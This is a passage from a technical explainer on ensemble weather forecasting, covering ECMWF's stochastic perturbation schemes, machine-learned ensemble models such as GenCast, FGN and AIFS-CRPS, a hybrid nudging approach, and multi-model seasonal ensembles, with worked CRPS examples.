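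The random number r must change slowly, or its effects cancel. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) gives the time step of the 2024 version of ECMWF's model as 450 seconds, so six hours contain 48 steps. In the storm example, a factor with a standard deviation of 0.5 that lasts all six hours gives the required 16% chance of a storm. If a new independent factor were drawn at each step, the total warming would have a standard deviation of only 0.5/√48 = 0.07 °C, and a storm would practically never develop. From 2010 ECMWF made r the sum of three random patterns.

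| Standard deviation | Distance over which values stay similar | Time over which values stay similar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 500 km | 6 hours |
| 0.18 | 1,000 km | 3 days |
| 0.06 | 2,000 km | 30 days |

The variances add, so r has a standard deviation of 0.55. ECMWF limits it to values between −1 and 1, so that no perturbation turns warming into cooling. The limit affects about 7% of the values.

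SPPT takes less than 2% of the model's running time, but Leutbecher and colleagues list several drawbacks. Where μ is constant, the same factor applies at every height, so warming of 1, 3 and 2 °C at three levels can become 1.4, 4.2 and 2.8 °C, but the strongest warming cannot move to another level. Where convection warms the air by 0.10 °C and radiation cools it by 0.10 °C, SPPT multiplies a total of zero and adds no uncertainty, although both numbers may be wrong. A variant with a separate random factor for each process avoids this cancellation and increases the spread where convection is active. The original scheme also assigned large errors to night-time cooling under clear skies, which models calculate fairly accurately. ECMWF later excluded clear-sky radiation from the perturbation.

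### Varying the constants during the forecast

The most serious drawback of SPPT is that it does not conserve water or energy. Suppose convection takes 2.0 mm of water out of the air in one column and all of it falls as rain. SPPT changes the amount taken from the air but leaves the rain at 2.0 mm, so the two no longer match.

The alternative, SPP (stochastically perturbed parametrisations), varies uncertain quantities inside each formula. The model then calculates the drying and the rain from the same altered quantities, so the two still agree.

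| Perturbation | Water leaving the air | Rain at the ground | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 0 |
| SPPT, r = 0.4 | 2.8 mm | 2.0 mm | 0.8 mm disappears |
| SPPT, r = −0.4 | 1.2 mm | 2.0 mm | 0.8 mm appears from nothing |
| SPP, cloud turns to rain faster | 2.3 mm | 2.3 mm | 0 |

The SPPT discrepancies do not cancel on average, as they should. In ten-year runs of the climate model EC-Earth, SPPT dried the air and raised the global mismatch between rain and evaporation from 0.016 to 0.16 mm a day. It also changed the net energy flux at the surface from −0.46 to −3.66 W/m². Climate modellers consider imbalances above about 1 W/m² unacceptable, and the warming effect of long-lived greenhouse gases from human activity is only about 3 W/m². In November 2016 ECMWF added a correction that gives the perturbed tendencies the same global total as the unperturbed ones. The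 correction balances a loss in one place with a gain elsewhere, which implies a transport of water and energy with no physical cause, as ECMWF acknowledges in its slides.

*Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* (Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of SPP that ECMWF adopted. This version varies 27 quantities, including the entrainment rate, the speed at which rain and snow fall, and the size of cloud droplets. Each quantity has its own probability distribution and its own random pattern, with length scales of 1,000 and 3,000 km and time scales of 3 and 30 days. For example, the roughness of hills too small for the grid varies between about 0.36 and 3 times its normal value, with an average of 1.

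Because the quantities drift during the forecast, members don't keep the same bias throughout, unlike members with fixed constants. But Palmer's objection to fixed constants still applies, because the formulas stay the same.

### Returning lost kinetic energy

SPPT and SPP both act through the parametrisations, but errors also arise in the simulated airflow. In the atmosphere, motions too small for the grid exchange energy with larger ones. A model loses some energy near the scale of its grid, and SKEB (stochastic kinetic energy backscatter) returns part of it to the resolved winds through random forcing.

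The amount of energy the scheme returns determines the size of the pushes. A random change in wind speed with mean zero and standard deviation s adds an average of s²/2 of kinetic energy per kilogram. If the model loses 0.02 J/kg in a time step and the scheme returns a quarter of that, 0.005 J/kg, then s = √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1 m/s.

ECMWF added SKEB to its ensemble in November 2010. Leutbecher and Palmer report that one version of the scheme reduced some persistent errors in how climate models simulate blocking, in which a stationary high diverts the usual westerly flow. *Stochastic Climate Theory and Modelling* (2014) reports that the scheme increased the ensemble's spread and reduced the error of its mean. At ECMWF, however, it contributed little when SPPT was also running.

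### Switching the schemes on and off

*Stochastic representations of model uncertainties* compares ensembles that have the same starting perturbations but different treatments of the physics. One set of experiments tested forecasts of the Madden-Julian oscillation, a large area of tropical cloud and rain that moves slowly east over the Indian and Pacific Oceans. These forecasts had 15 members, ran for 32 days, and started on 104 dates between 1989 and 2014.

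With starting perturbations alone, the spread was much smaller than the error. SPPT added considerable spread and lowered the error between days 10 and 20, although the drop in error was not statistically significant. An early version of SPP added even more spread and slightly raised the error. Shortening its random patterns to 500 km and six hours removed most of the extra spread, which confirms that slow variation matters. Both schemes generally improved the probability scores, particularly in the tropics during the first week, but SPP scored worse than SPPT for most variables.

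Perturbed physics can also improve a single forecast. ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations helps to set the weights in the analysis. In June and July 2015, ECMWF ran this ensemble with no perturbations to the physics, with two versions of SPPT, and with SPP. All three perturbed versions led to considerably better forecasts from the unperturbed member, with only minor differences between them. *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026) explains the underlying danger for ensemble Kalman filters, which give the model too much weight and produce overconfident analyses if the members are too similar.

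The schemes also change the average weather in the model, even though the random numbers average zero. For example, air can hold only a limited amount of water vapour, so adding moisture and removing it do not have equal and opposite effects. In seasonal runs for 1981 to 2010, SPPT reduced the average error in the heat radiated to space by about 5% but increased the error in winds at 10 hPa, high in the stratosphere, by about 17%.

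### Why ECMWF replaced SPPT with SPP

SPP needed several years of adjustment before its forecasts could compete. ECMWF adopted it in November 2024 for its medium-range and monthly ensembles and for data assimilation, and postponed the switch for seasonal forecasts to a later upgrade. ECMWF switched mainly for physical consistency. In a test run with SPPT, the water left unaccounted for was in places nearly as large as the rainfall. With SPP, it was about as small as in a run without perturbations.

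Leutbecher and colleagues also compared the schemes' forecast skill on 282 start dates, using eight members on the 9 km grid. They scored the forecasts with the fair CRPS, which corrects for the small ensemble. Temperature forecasts in the tropics at 500 and 250 hPa improved by about 10%, while tropical wind forecasts became 1–2% worse at some levels. Upper-air spread outside the tropics fell by 1–2%. For the Madden-Julian oscillation, the new version of SPP had less spread than SPPT, and its spread matched the error much better, the reverse of the result for the early version.

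SPPT's effect on the average weather had partly cancelled the model's own biases, so some of those biases grew when ECMWF removed SPPT. Leutbecher and colleagues still consider the removal an advantage for model development, because the perturbed members now have much the same biases as the unperturbed model.

SPP increased the spread of ten-metre wind forecasts two days ahead by around 25%, and the forecasts improved. ECMWF revised SPP in its May 2026 upgrade to reduce that spread.

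### Grid, time step and numerical precision

Two runs with identical physics and starting states can still differ if they solve the equations in different ways. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and decays at a rate of 1 per hour. Its exact value after an hour is 0.37. A program that divides the hour into equal steps, and at each step subtracts the current value times the step length in hours, gets 0 with one step, 0.25 with two and 0.32 with four. Weather models use better methods, but their time steps also leave errors.

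An ensemble whose members had different time steps or grids would have the same weakness as one with fixed constants, since each member would keep its own bias. Some researchers have therefore added random terms to the numerics. ECMWF's model calculates where the air arriving at each grid point came from, and this estimate is least certain where the wind changes sharply over a short distance. *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties* proposes shifting these points of origin at random, by larger amounts where successive estimates differ more. A related scheme in a US Navy model randomly varies the positions of tropical cyclones from member to member.

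Grid spacing also affects how fast members separate. Palmer cites experiments in which perturbations about 100 km across grew faster on finer grids, even when the spacing shrank from 2 km to 1 km. An ensemble run on a finer grid can therefore spread more from the same starting perturbations.

Modellers also choose the numerical precision. Weather models traditionally stored each number in 64 bits, but Palmer reports that ensemble skill stayed the same when almost the whole model used 32. For large parts of the model, 16 bits may be enough. They are not enough everywhere, because near 285 K (12 °C) a standard 16-bit number can change only in steps of 0.25 K. If the physics warms the air by 0.05 K per time step, the computer rounds the change away every time, so the modelled air never warms. With 32 bits, the steps are about 0.00003 K.

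### A finer grid or more members

Lower precision frees computing time that forecasters can use for a finer grid or more members. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of columns and usually requires a time step half as long, so each member needs about eight times as much computing. A computer that can run 50 members at 9 km could run about 400 at 18 km or 6 at 4.5 km.

The CRPS of a fair sample is proportional to 1 + 1/n (see the second section), so going from 50 members to 400 improves the score by 1.7%. The coarser grid therefore helps only if it worsens each member's forecast by less than that. Going from 50 members to 6 worsens the score by 14%, so the finer grid must reduce the underlying score by about 13% to make up for it. Near 50 members, a moderate change in either direction rarely improves the CRPS much. Forecasts of rare events need many members, which favours the coarser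 grid, while small, intense features such as the core of a tropical cyclone favour the finer one.

Palmer argues for a global ensemble with a 1 km grid, which would resolve deep convection and the waves that mountains create, making two of the most uncertain parametrisations unnecessary. By the same arithmetic, each member would need more than 700 times as much computing as at 9 km. Even that grid would not resolve some processes, such as turbulence in calm, stable air near the ground, which may need a spacing of about one metre.

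### Real randomness or a repair for low spread

Forecasters disagree about what the random terms represent. Palmer thinks they correct the mistaken belief, as old as computer forecasting, that a numerical model must be deterministic because the equations of motion are. Palmer also rejects the criticism that SPPT is ad hoc, arguing that a simple scheme need not be simplistic. In 2018 Palmer added that no alternative had achieved better scores, but SPP has since weakened that argument.

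The meteorologist Peter Clark objects to arbitrary random perturbations and arbitrary mixtures of model versions because their results are hard to interpret. Clark prefers randomness derived from the physics of turbulence and reports that it can make simulated thunderstorms form at more realistic times.

Part of the dispute comes from combining two kinds of uncertainty. *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) separates the variation that exists in nature from ignorance about the right formula. Palmer made a similar distinction in 1999. Different formulas or constants represent uncertainty about the average effect of small processes, while SPPT represents the variation around that average, so Palmer saw a case for using both. In practice the two are hard to separate, since SPPT's random numbers may also stand in for systematic errors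 that change with the weather and only look random.

High-resolution simulations can test SPPT directly. Researchers average a detailed simulation over large cells and measure how much the small-scale effects vary when the large-scale conditions are the same. Early studies of this kind gave SPPT some support, but *Constraining stochastic parametrisation schemes using high-resolution simulations* (2019) notes that one of the main studies did not check whether this variation was linearly related to the average tendency, as SPPT assumes. The simulations also showed variation where the average tendency was zero, whereas SPPT produces none there.

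The Plant-Craig approach has a clearer physical basis, but it does not supply the missing spread. In Canadian tests, a stochastic convection scheme of this type produced grid-scale noise that did not grow significantly compared with SPPT's perturbations. The number of clouds in a grid cell does vary randomly, but SPPT evidently adds more than this variation.

*Stochastic representations of model uncertainties* accepts that one could view stochastic schemes as calibration inside the model. A statistical correction after the forecast could also widen the distribution, with far less computing. But the effects of random terms in the model develop with the day's weather and remain consistent between places, which is an advantage.

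There is good evidence that unresolved processes vary in ways an averaged formula misses, but much less evidence that SPPT or SPP gives this variation the right size and pattern. Developers adjust the schemes until the ensemble has adequate spread, so perturbations to the physics can compensate for starting perturbations that are too small without anyone noticing. The 2024 upgrade showed how closely the two kinds of perturbation are linked, because introducing SPP and improving the ensemble of data assimilations allowed ECMWF to reduce the size of its singular-vector starting perturbations.

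## Machine-learned models that generate members

Like physical models, the leading machine-learned weather models produce about 50 complete versions of how the weather could unfold. These models are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, known as weights, that developers tune until the output matches examples of past weather. Developers could instead train a neural network to take in today's analysis and give the chance of every amount of rain at every place in a single calculation, without an ensemble.

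### Separate probabilities and the next time step

Part of the reason is that joint probabilities cannot be worked out from separate ones, as in the example of the two tributaries in the second section. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that this limitation applies to a set of networks that each forecast one place, however well each network scores.

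Complete states are also how these models reach long lead times. Most of them forecast only 6 or 12 hours ahead, then take their own output as the input for the next step. If Xᵗ is the state of the global atmosphere after t steps, and each step uses the two latest states, the probability of a whole sequence is

P(X¹, …, Xᵀ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = P(X¹ | X⁰, X⁻¹) × P(X² | X¹, X⁰) × … × P(Xᵀ | Xᵀ⁻¹, Xᵀ⁻²).

Every factor after the first depends on a complete state from the step before, which a list of separate distributions does not contain. Suppose a storm will be in exactly one of ten neighbouring grid cells in six hours, with equal chances. A network that treats the cells separately correctly gives each a 10% chance. To continue the forecast, the forecaster has to draw a state from those ten probabilities. If the draws are independent, 35% of the states have no storm, 39% have one and 26% have two or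 more, so about 61% of the runs continue from a state that cannot occur.

Developers could avoid the steps by training a separate output for each lead time, but users would still lack the joint probabilities.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

The machine-learned weather models of 2022 and 2023 mostly gave a single forecast. Their developers trained them to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes.

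Suppose the storm drops 10 mm of rain on its cell and none on the other nine. A forecast that puts all 10 mm in one cell is right 10% of the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 10 mm in two cells, the one where rain was forecast and the one where it fell, so its squared errors add up to 200, or 180 on average across all outcomes. A forecast of 1 mm in every cell always has a total squared error of 90, so training favours it, although the storm never produces that pattern.

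Starting such a network from many perturbed analyses gives members that are all blurred. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues built an ensemble this way for comparison in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), and its spread was clearly too small. It matched or beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 86% of the measures for regional averages, but on only 50% for regional maximums.

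### Refining noise into weather

Price and colleagues' main model was GenCast, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They trained it on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which is a set of analyses recomputed for past dates with one version of a physical model. GenCast is a diffusion model, a type of network that developers also use to generate images. It makes one 12-hour step of one member as follows:

1. Fill a global map of every variable with random noise.
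2. Give the network the noisy map and the two latest weather states, and have it estimate the noise-free change over the next 12 hours.
3. Move the map towards that estimate, so that less noise remains.
4. Repeat this for 20 rounds, then add the resulting change to the latest state.

For training, the developers take a real 12-hour change, add a known amount of noise and adjust the weights so that the network recovers the original as closely as possible. They measure closeness by squared error, yet the finished members are sharp. In the storm example, the first estimate is close to the blurred average of 1 mm in each cell. But by chance, the noise makes the storm more likely in some cells than in others. As the noise shrinks, fewer outcomes fit the partly refined map, so their average sharpens until the storm is in one cell. Starting from different noise can put the storm in another cell.

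The refinement takes a lot of computing by the standards of these models. Each forecast step needs 39 passes through the network, so a 15-day forecast of 30 steps needs 1,170. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing by first making an ordinary single forecast. A second model, closely related to diffusion models, then turns that forecast into different members.

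### Training on the CRPS

Most newer systems need only one pass per step because their developers train them on a score for ensembles, the CRPS. To train ECMWF's version, AIFS-CRPS, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) start two or four copies of the network from the same past analysis and feed different random numbers into the internal layers of each. They score the resulting ensemble of six-hour forecasts against the next analysis and adjust the weights to lower the score. Later in training, the forecasts extend up to 72 hours ahead.

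For two members x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the fair CRPS is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The first part penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards distance between the members. Suppose a town's temperature will be 0 or 10 °C with equal probability, depending on whether a front arrives. If both members always forecast 5 °C, the score is 5. If each member independently forecasts 0 or 10 °C at random, the average distance is 5 both to the outcome and between the members, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Training on the CRPS therefore favours members that each forecast one of the possible outcomes, whereas training on squared error would favour a constant forecast of 5 °C.

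The fair CRPS has one defect as a training target. If x₁ is exactly right and x₂ is 10 °C too warm, the two parts of the score cancel and the result is a perfect 0. Lang and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" CRPS, which is 95% the fair score and 5% the ordinary one. The same pair then scores 0.125, which is enough for training to move the second member closer to the observed value.

### Coherent maps from separate scores

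The training score adds up the CRPS of each variable at each place, so members with the wrong correlations between places could score just as well as members with the right ones. Alet and colleagues still produced realistic maps with a model called FGN, and they attribute this to how the random numbers enter the model.

FGN uses only 32 random numbers for each step of each member. These numbers alter the network's computation in the same way everywhere on the globe, so for a given starting state, the 87 million output values can vary in only 32 independent ways.

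A shared random number helps a network forecast related temperatures in neighbouring towns. Suppose two such towns each have a temperature distribution with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and they are nearly always warm or cold together. If the network used a separate random number for each town, it could match both distributions but leave the two temperatures unrelated. With one shared number z, it can give 10 + 2z in both. It could also give 10 + 2z in one and 10 − 2z in the other with the same CRPS, but such opposite responses are much harder to produce because the network applies the same weights in both towns and their weather is similar to begin with.

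Alet and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and it does not guarantee correct correlations, but the test results support it. In forecasts for 2023, FGN's CRPS was on average 8.7% better than GenCast's for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maxima, even though GenCast's training covers the whole map jointly. A simplified FGN trained only on single steps still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

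AIFS-CRPS uses separate random numbers for each point of its internal grid, and its members still keep realistic detail throughout a 15-day forecast. A model can therefore produce plausible maps without a small set of random numbers shared across the grid.

Some FGN humidity fields contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the model's internal mesh, and one of the model's networks produced unstable forecasts until the developers retrained it. In early versions of AIFS-CRPS, small errors built up from step to step and made smooth pressure contours wiggly. Lang and colleagues fixed this by coarsening the previous state before adding the forecast change to it.

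### Several networks in one ensemble

The random numbers represent what the starting state leaves undetermined. The weights are also uncertain, because the training data are finite and another training run would have produced different weights. FGN therefore consists of four separately trained networks, each of which generates 14 members of a 56-member ensemble.

Google's newest model, which Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *WeatherNext 3*, generates 64 members from only two networks. To compensate for having so few networks, it uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. In training, the members being compared have the same part switched off, so dropout adds no spread between them. In a real forecast, each member has a different part switched off, which widens the ensemble. This helps because a network is more accurate on the years it was trained on than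 on new ones, so the spread that suited the training years is too small for later years.

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) uses dropout as the only source of randomness within each network. Its ensemble has three networks with 17 members each. Using one network instead of three worsened the CRPS by only 0.8%, while using a network with less than a third as many weights worsened it by 5.2%.

### Comparisons with physical ensembles

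| Learned ensemble | Test period | ECMWF ensemble it faced | Result by CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast, 50 members | 2019 | 50 members, 0.2° grid | Significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time |
| AIFS-CRPS, 50 members | February to September 2024 | 50 members, 9 km grid | 5–20% better for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere |
| Sonny-ENS, 51 members | 2022 | 50 members, 0.2° grid | Better on 96% of 570 combinations, and 8.3% better on average for the main variables |

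GenCast, since superseded, also did well on tests that depend on joint outcomes. Price and colleagues converted its wind forecasts at 5,344 wind farm sites into power and added up the output of each region. For these totals, GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble up to two days ahead. Its tropical cyclone tracks one to four days ahead were as accurate as ECMWF tracks issued 12 hours later.

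The AIFS-CRPS test is the fairest of the three because both ensembles started from the same 50 perturbed states. At the 100 hPa level and higher in the atmosphere, AIFS-CRPS was often worse than the other ensemble, probably because its training score gave little weight to those levels. Its precipitation forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse after that.

Sonny-ENS needs little computing. Cheon trained it in the equivalent of 2.7 days on one older-generation graphics processor, compared with 490 chip-days for each FGN network, and it produces a 15-day ensemble in 69 seconds. The comparison with ECMWF's ensemble favoured Sonny-ENS, however, because it started from ERA5, which also served as the truth. ERA5 draws on observations made up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, whereas ECMWF's ensemble started from its operational analyses. When Sonny-ENS also started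 from those analyses, its CRPS was 8.8–13.9% worse one day ahead, but less than 1.5% worse after day ten. Its lead over the physical ensemble is therefore more convincing at long lead times than at short ones. FGN, which has a much finer grid, beat Sonny-ENS by 6.3%.

NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, runs a learned ensemble of 31 members called AIGEFS. It uses about 9% as much computing as NOAA's physical ensemble. NOAA has described its skill both as comparable to the physical ensemble's and as 18 to 24 hours better. That difference is large, since physical forecasting has traditionally taken about ten years to gain one day of skill.

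Learned models keep improving quickly. Rasp and colleagues compared forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026 by WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS, the version of AIFS-CRPS that ECMWF now runs operationally. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better for upper-air variables in the first week of the forecasts. Six weeks is a short test, but the difference appeared in all these variables.

Results at weather stations are more mixed. Kocsis and Baran found that ECMWF's uncorrected physical ensemble beat the learned one for ten-metre wind at more stations than it lost, at every lead time, in the tropics and in both hemispheres. In ECMWF's published scores for the same variable, averaged over each region, the learned model had done better in two of the three regions. Comparisons with analyses probably make learned models look somewhat better than they are, because developers train them to forecast analyses.

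The advantage narrows at longer range. Lang and colleagues ran eight-member forecasts for 46 days from 260 dates. After they removed each model's average errors, AIFS-CRPS was clearly better than the physical model for the first two to three weeks and about equal to it afterwards. ECMWF now issues experimental machine-learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead, according to its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

### Is the spread right?

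In Cheon's tests, the ratio of spread to error for Sonny-ENS averaged 0.99, where 1 is ideal. Most of the initial differences created by dropout were in the tropics, but over three days the spread of the 500 hPa height grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50°N and only 1.5 at the equator. This pattern of growth is physically sensible, since its map has a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of how unstable the large-scale flow is. Nothing in the training specified the pattern, so the network evidently learned where errors grow from the data alone.

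ECMWF's learned ensemble has too much spread outside the tropics in the first days. Lang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the singular vectors, perturbations that ECMWF adds to the starting states to give its less accurate physical model enough spread. The training method may also contribute. It starts all the copies from one analysis, so the random numbers have to account for errors in that analysis as well as the network's own errors. Perturbing the starting states in a forecast then counts part of the uncertainty twice. If the random numbers alone give the right spread of 1.0, and independent perturbations have a spread of 0.5, the total is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, or 12% too much.

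WeatherNext 3 has the opposite problem with tropical cyclones. Its members differ too little in their forecasts of a storm's intensity and size, and the problem is worse than in the previous version. Rasp and colleagues think the larger network may have fitted the cyclones in its training data too closely.

### Extremes and records

A network trained on past weather has few examples of very rare events and none of events more extreme than any on record. Price and colleagues found GenCast better than ECMWF's ensemble at predicting temperatures and winds above the 99.99th percentile for the place and season. However, they judged both against analyses, which smooth out local peaks.

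Polichtchouk and colleagues compared forecasts five days ahead with station readings across the northern hemisphere. Both ensembles produced strong winds and heavy rain too rarely, but AIFS ENS underpredicted them more than the physical ensemble did. In tropical cyclones, the strongest winds in AIFS ENS were 23–30 knots too low, compared with 10–15 knots for the physical ensemble. AIFS ENS represented extreme cold better. Because AIFS ENS had a 28 km grid and the physical ensemble a 9 km grid, these results cannot separate the effects of machine learning from those of a coarser grid.

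The heatwave of 19 July 2022, when England passed 40 °C for the first time, tested whether a machine-learned model could forecast a record. Cheon had trained Sonny-ENS on the years up to 2018. Five days ahead, its average forecast for England and northern France was 7.7 °C above normal, and individual members ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 °C above. The actual figure was 9.35 °C, well within that range. This is encouraging, but it is one event averaged over a large area, and although 40 °C was a record for England, the training data include much hotter places. There is even less evidence on heavy rain. Rasp and colleagues stopped their evaluation at 4 mm in six hours because correct forecasts of larger amounts were too rare to score reliably.

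### Physical models behind the learned ones

Learned models still depend on physical ones for their training data. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that a reanalysis uses the relationships in a physical model to fill the gaps between observations, so networks trained on it learn those relationships. They also learn its biases, which are considerable for precipitation and surface temperature. Price and colleagues left precipitation out of their main results, as did Alet and colleagues, because they did not trust the data they would have had to use as ground truth.

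Training partly on observations reduces this problem. WeatherNext 3 has an extra output trained on weather station readings. At stations not used in training, its CRPS for two-metre temperature at short lead times was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble. Statistical correction would also give a physical ensemble some of this gain, but the comparison included only an adjustment for altitude.

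Machine-learned models still start their forecasts from analyses. WeatherNext 3 combines the analysis with the latest satellite images, which are at least five hours newer, so it can start a new forecast every hour. This gains two to three hours of lead time for rain.

ECMWF is testing a model, AI-DOP, that learns from observations alone, with no reanalysis in training and no analysis at the start of a forecast. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes a prototype that has begun to run in real time. The model processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, builds an internal estimate of the state of the atmosphere, and forecasts from that estimate. ECMWF runs two versions daily, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km.

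AI-DOP could deliver forecasts within minutes of the latest observations, but it currently uses only some of the available observations. In 2024, Lang and colleagues judged that no system of this kind yet outperformed physical data assimilation. An ensemble built this way would have no perturbed analyses to start from, so the network would also have to represent uncertainty in the starting state.

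### Steering a physical ensemble with a learned one

Learned ensembles are strongest for large-scale weather, and the 9 km physical model is better at small, intense features. Polichtchouk and colleagues describe a hybrid that uses each where it is stronger. They first run a learned ensemble on a coarse grid of about 120 km. They then run the physical ensemble with an extra term in its equations, a technique called spectral nudging:

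∂X/∂t = (the model's usual terms) − (X_physical − X_learned)/τ.

X is either humidity-adjusted temperature or the local spin of the wind, and τ is 12 hours. If a physical member is 2 °C warmer than its learned counterpart over a large region and nothing else affects the difference, the difference shrinks to 0.74 °C after 12 hours and 0.27 °C after 24. The term applies only below the stratosphere and only to patterns longer than about 2,000 km, so smaller features develop freely. It reaches full strength over the first 12 hours.

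Each physical member is nudged towards its own machine-learned forecast, which started from the same perturbed state. Nudging all 50 members towards a single forecast would have destroyed most of the large-scale spread.

Polichtchouk and colleagues tested the hybrid with 50 members on 207 start dates between October 2025 and May 2026. Compared with the ordinary physical ensemble, it gained up to two days of lead time in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. Its errors fell by more than its spread did, so the two remained in reasonable balance.

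| | Physical | Hybrid | AIFS ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time gained for cyclone tracks | (baseline) | 12–24 hours | 12–36 hours |
| Shortfall in cyclones' strongest winds | 10–15 knots | about the same | 23–30 knots |
| Ten-metre wind at northern stations | Second | Best | Worst |
| Two-metre temperature at northern stations | Worst | Slightly better | Best by far |

Near the ground, the gains reached 15% when measured against ECMWF's analysis but were typically only 1–3% against weather stations. The hybrid provides fine detail and the full range of physical output, but it gives up a learned model's main saving in computation because it still runs the physical ensemble, and nudging adds about 9% to that computation. ECMWF may also have to retrain the learned part whenever it changes the analysis.

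## Ensembles of independently built models

A multi-model ensemble combines models that separate teams have built with different grids, numerical methods and parametrisations, so it includes differences that perturbing a single model leaves out. Palmer, Alessandri and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a European Multimodel Ensemble System for Seasonal-to-Interannual Prediction (DEMETER)*, give a pragmatic reason for using one: no theory supplies a probability distribution for model error, but several institutes have already built models more or less independently.

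*The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting* (Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer, 2005) traces the idea back to human forecasters. In 1963 Frederick Sanders found that the average of a group's probability forecasts was more skilful than the forecasts of its best member. Many researchers doubted that this would work for models, because it is not obvious how a pool can gain skill from models worse than its best one.

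### How a worse model can help

The simplest way to combine ensembles is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their distributions. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that model i gives to an outcome at or below t, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the blend is

F(t) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(t).

With equal weights and equally large ensembles, this is the same as putting all the members into one ensemble.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues work out the CRPS of such a blend. At threshold t, the error of model i is eᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) − H(t − y), where y is the outcome and H is the step function from the third section. The blend's error is the weighted average of the models' errors, and its square is

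(Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ)² = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ² − Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)².

Integrating over all thresholds gives

CRPS of the blend = Σᵢ wᵢCRPSᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ, with Cᵢⱼ = ∫ [Fᵢ(t) − Fⱼ(t)]² dt.

The first sum is the weighted mean of the models' individual scores. Cᵢⱼ measures how much two forecast distributions differ and is never negative, so the blend never scores worse than that weighted mean, though it may score worse than the best model.

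For single-valued forecasts, the CRPS is the absolute error and C is the distance between the two forecasts. The table shows two pairs of such forecasts, with equal weights and an outcome of 20 °C.

| Forecasts | Scores | Mean score | Difference term | Score of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 24 °C | 2 and 4 | 3 | ¼ × 6 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 22 and 24 °C | 2 and 4 | 3 | ¼ × 2 = 0.5 | 2.5 |

The worse forecast is 24 °C in both cases. Averaging it with a forecast of 18 °C improves on the 18 °C forecast because the two errors have opposite signs, but averaging it with a forecast of 22 °C gives a worse result than the 22 °C forecast alone.

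More generally, let a be the average score of the better model, b that of the worse one, and w the weight of the worse one. The blend beats the better model if

b − a < (1 − w)C.

A worse model can therefore help if it differs enough from the better one to make up for its lower skill. Giving it a smaller weight makes this condition easier to meet. If b − a is as large as C, as it is for 22 and 24 °C, no weight will help.

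A blend can beat both of its models even when their errors have the same sign. Suppose one model forecasts 22 °C today and 24 °C tomorrow, the other forecasts the reverse, and the outcome is 20 °C on both days. Both models are too warm each day and average a score of 3, but the blend scores 2.5 each day. The blend does better than either model because the better model changes from day to day.

### Seven seasonal models

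The European project DEMETER tested multi-model seasonal forecasts. It used seven global models of the ocean and atmosphere, from institutes in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom and from ECMWF. Each model produced nine-member ensembles of retrospective six-month forecasts, starting on the first day of February, May, August and November from 1980 to 2001. The researchers subtracted each model's average error and pooled all 63 members with equal weights.

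For the sea surface temperature in the central equatorial Pacific, which rises and falls with El Niño, the pool was no better than the best single model. Three months ahead, the correlation with the actual temperature was 0.89 for the pool's mean and between 0.66 and 0.89 for the single models. But the models' ranking changed with the season, the lead time and the quantity being forecast, so a forecaster who had to choose one model for everything would often not have had the best one. Across eight combinations of season and lead time, Hagedorn and colleagues found that six of the seven models were best at least once, and one of these was best in two cases and worst in another. The seventh model was poor at forecasting sea surface temperature but among the best for air pressure over Europe.

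The pool had a larger advantage in probability forecasts. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over always forecasting an event's long-term frequency, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. For above-normal summer temperatures in the tropics, forecast one month ahead, the seven single models were all overconfident and scored between −0.06 and 0.10, while the pool scored 0.20.

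A forecast for one grid point shows how the pool reduces such overconfidence. Two models gave a 100% chance of a month more than 1 °C above normal, and the other five gave no chance. The pooled probability was about 30%. The month did turn out that warm, so the Brier score was 0 for the first two models and 1 for the other five, an average of 0.71. The pool scored 0.49. The two successful models did better than the pool here, but they were not the best in another case that Hagedorn and colleagues show.

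Palmer and colleagues compared temperature forecasts over eight regions, four start dates, two lead times and four events, and scored them on how well they separated times when an event happened from times when it did not. The pool of models beat the single model in 90% of the comparisons. The pool never scored worse than always forecasting the event's long-term frequency, while single models did so in 25 cases.

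### The same number of members

These comparisons favour the pool because it has 63 members and each model has only nine. Under the rule from the second section, enlarging a fair sample from nine members to 63 should improve the CRPS by 8.6%, even if all the members come from one model.

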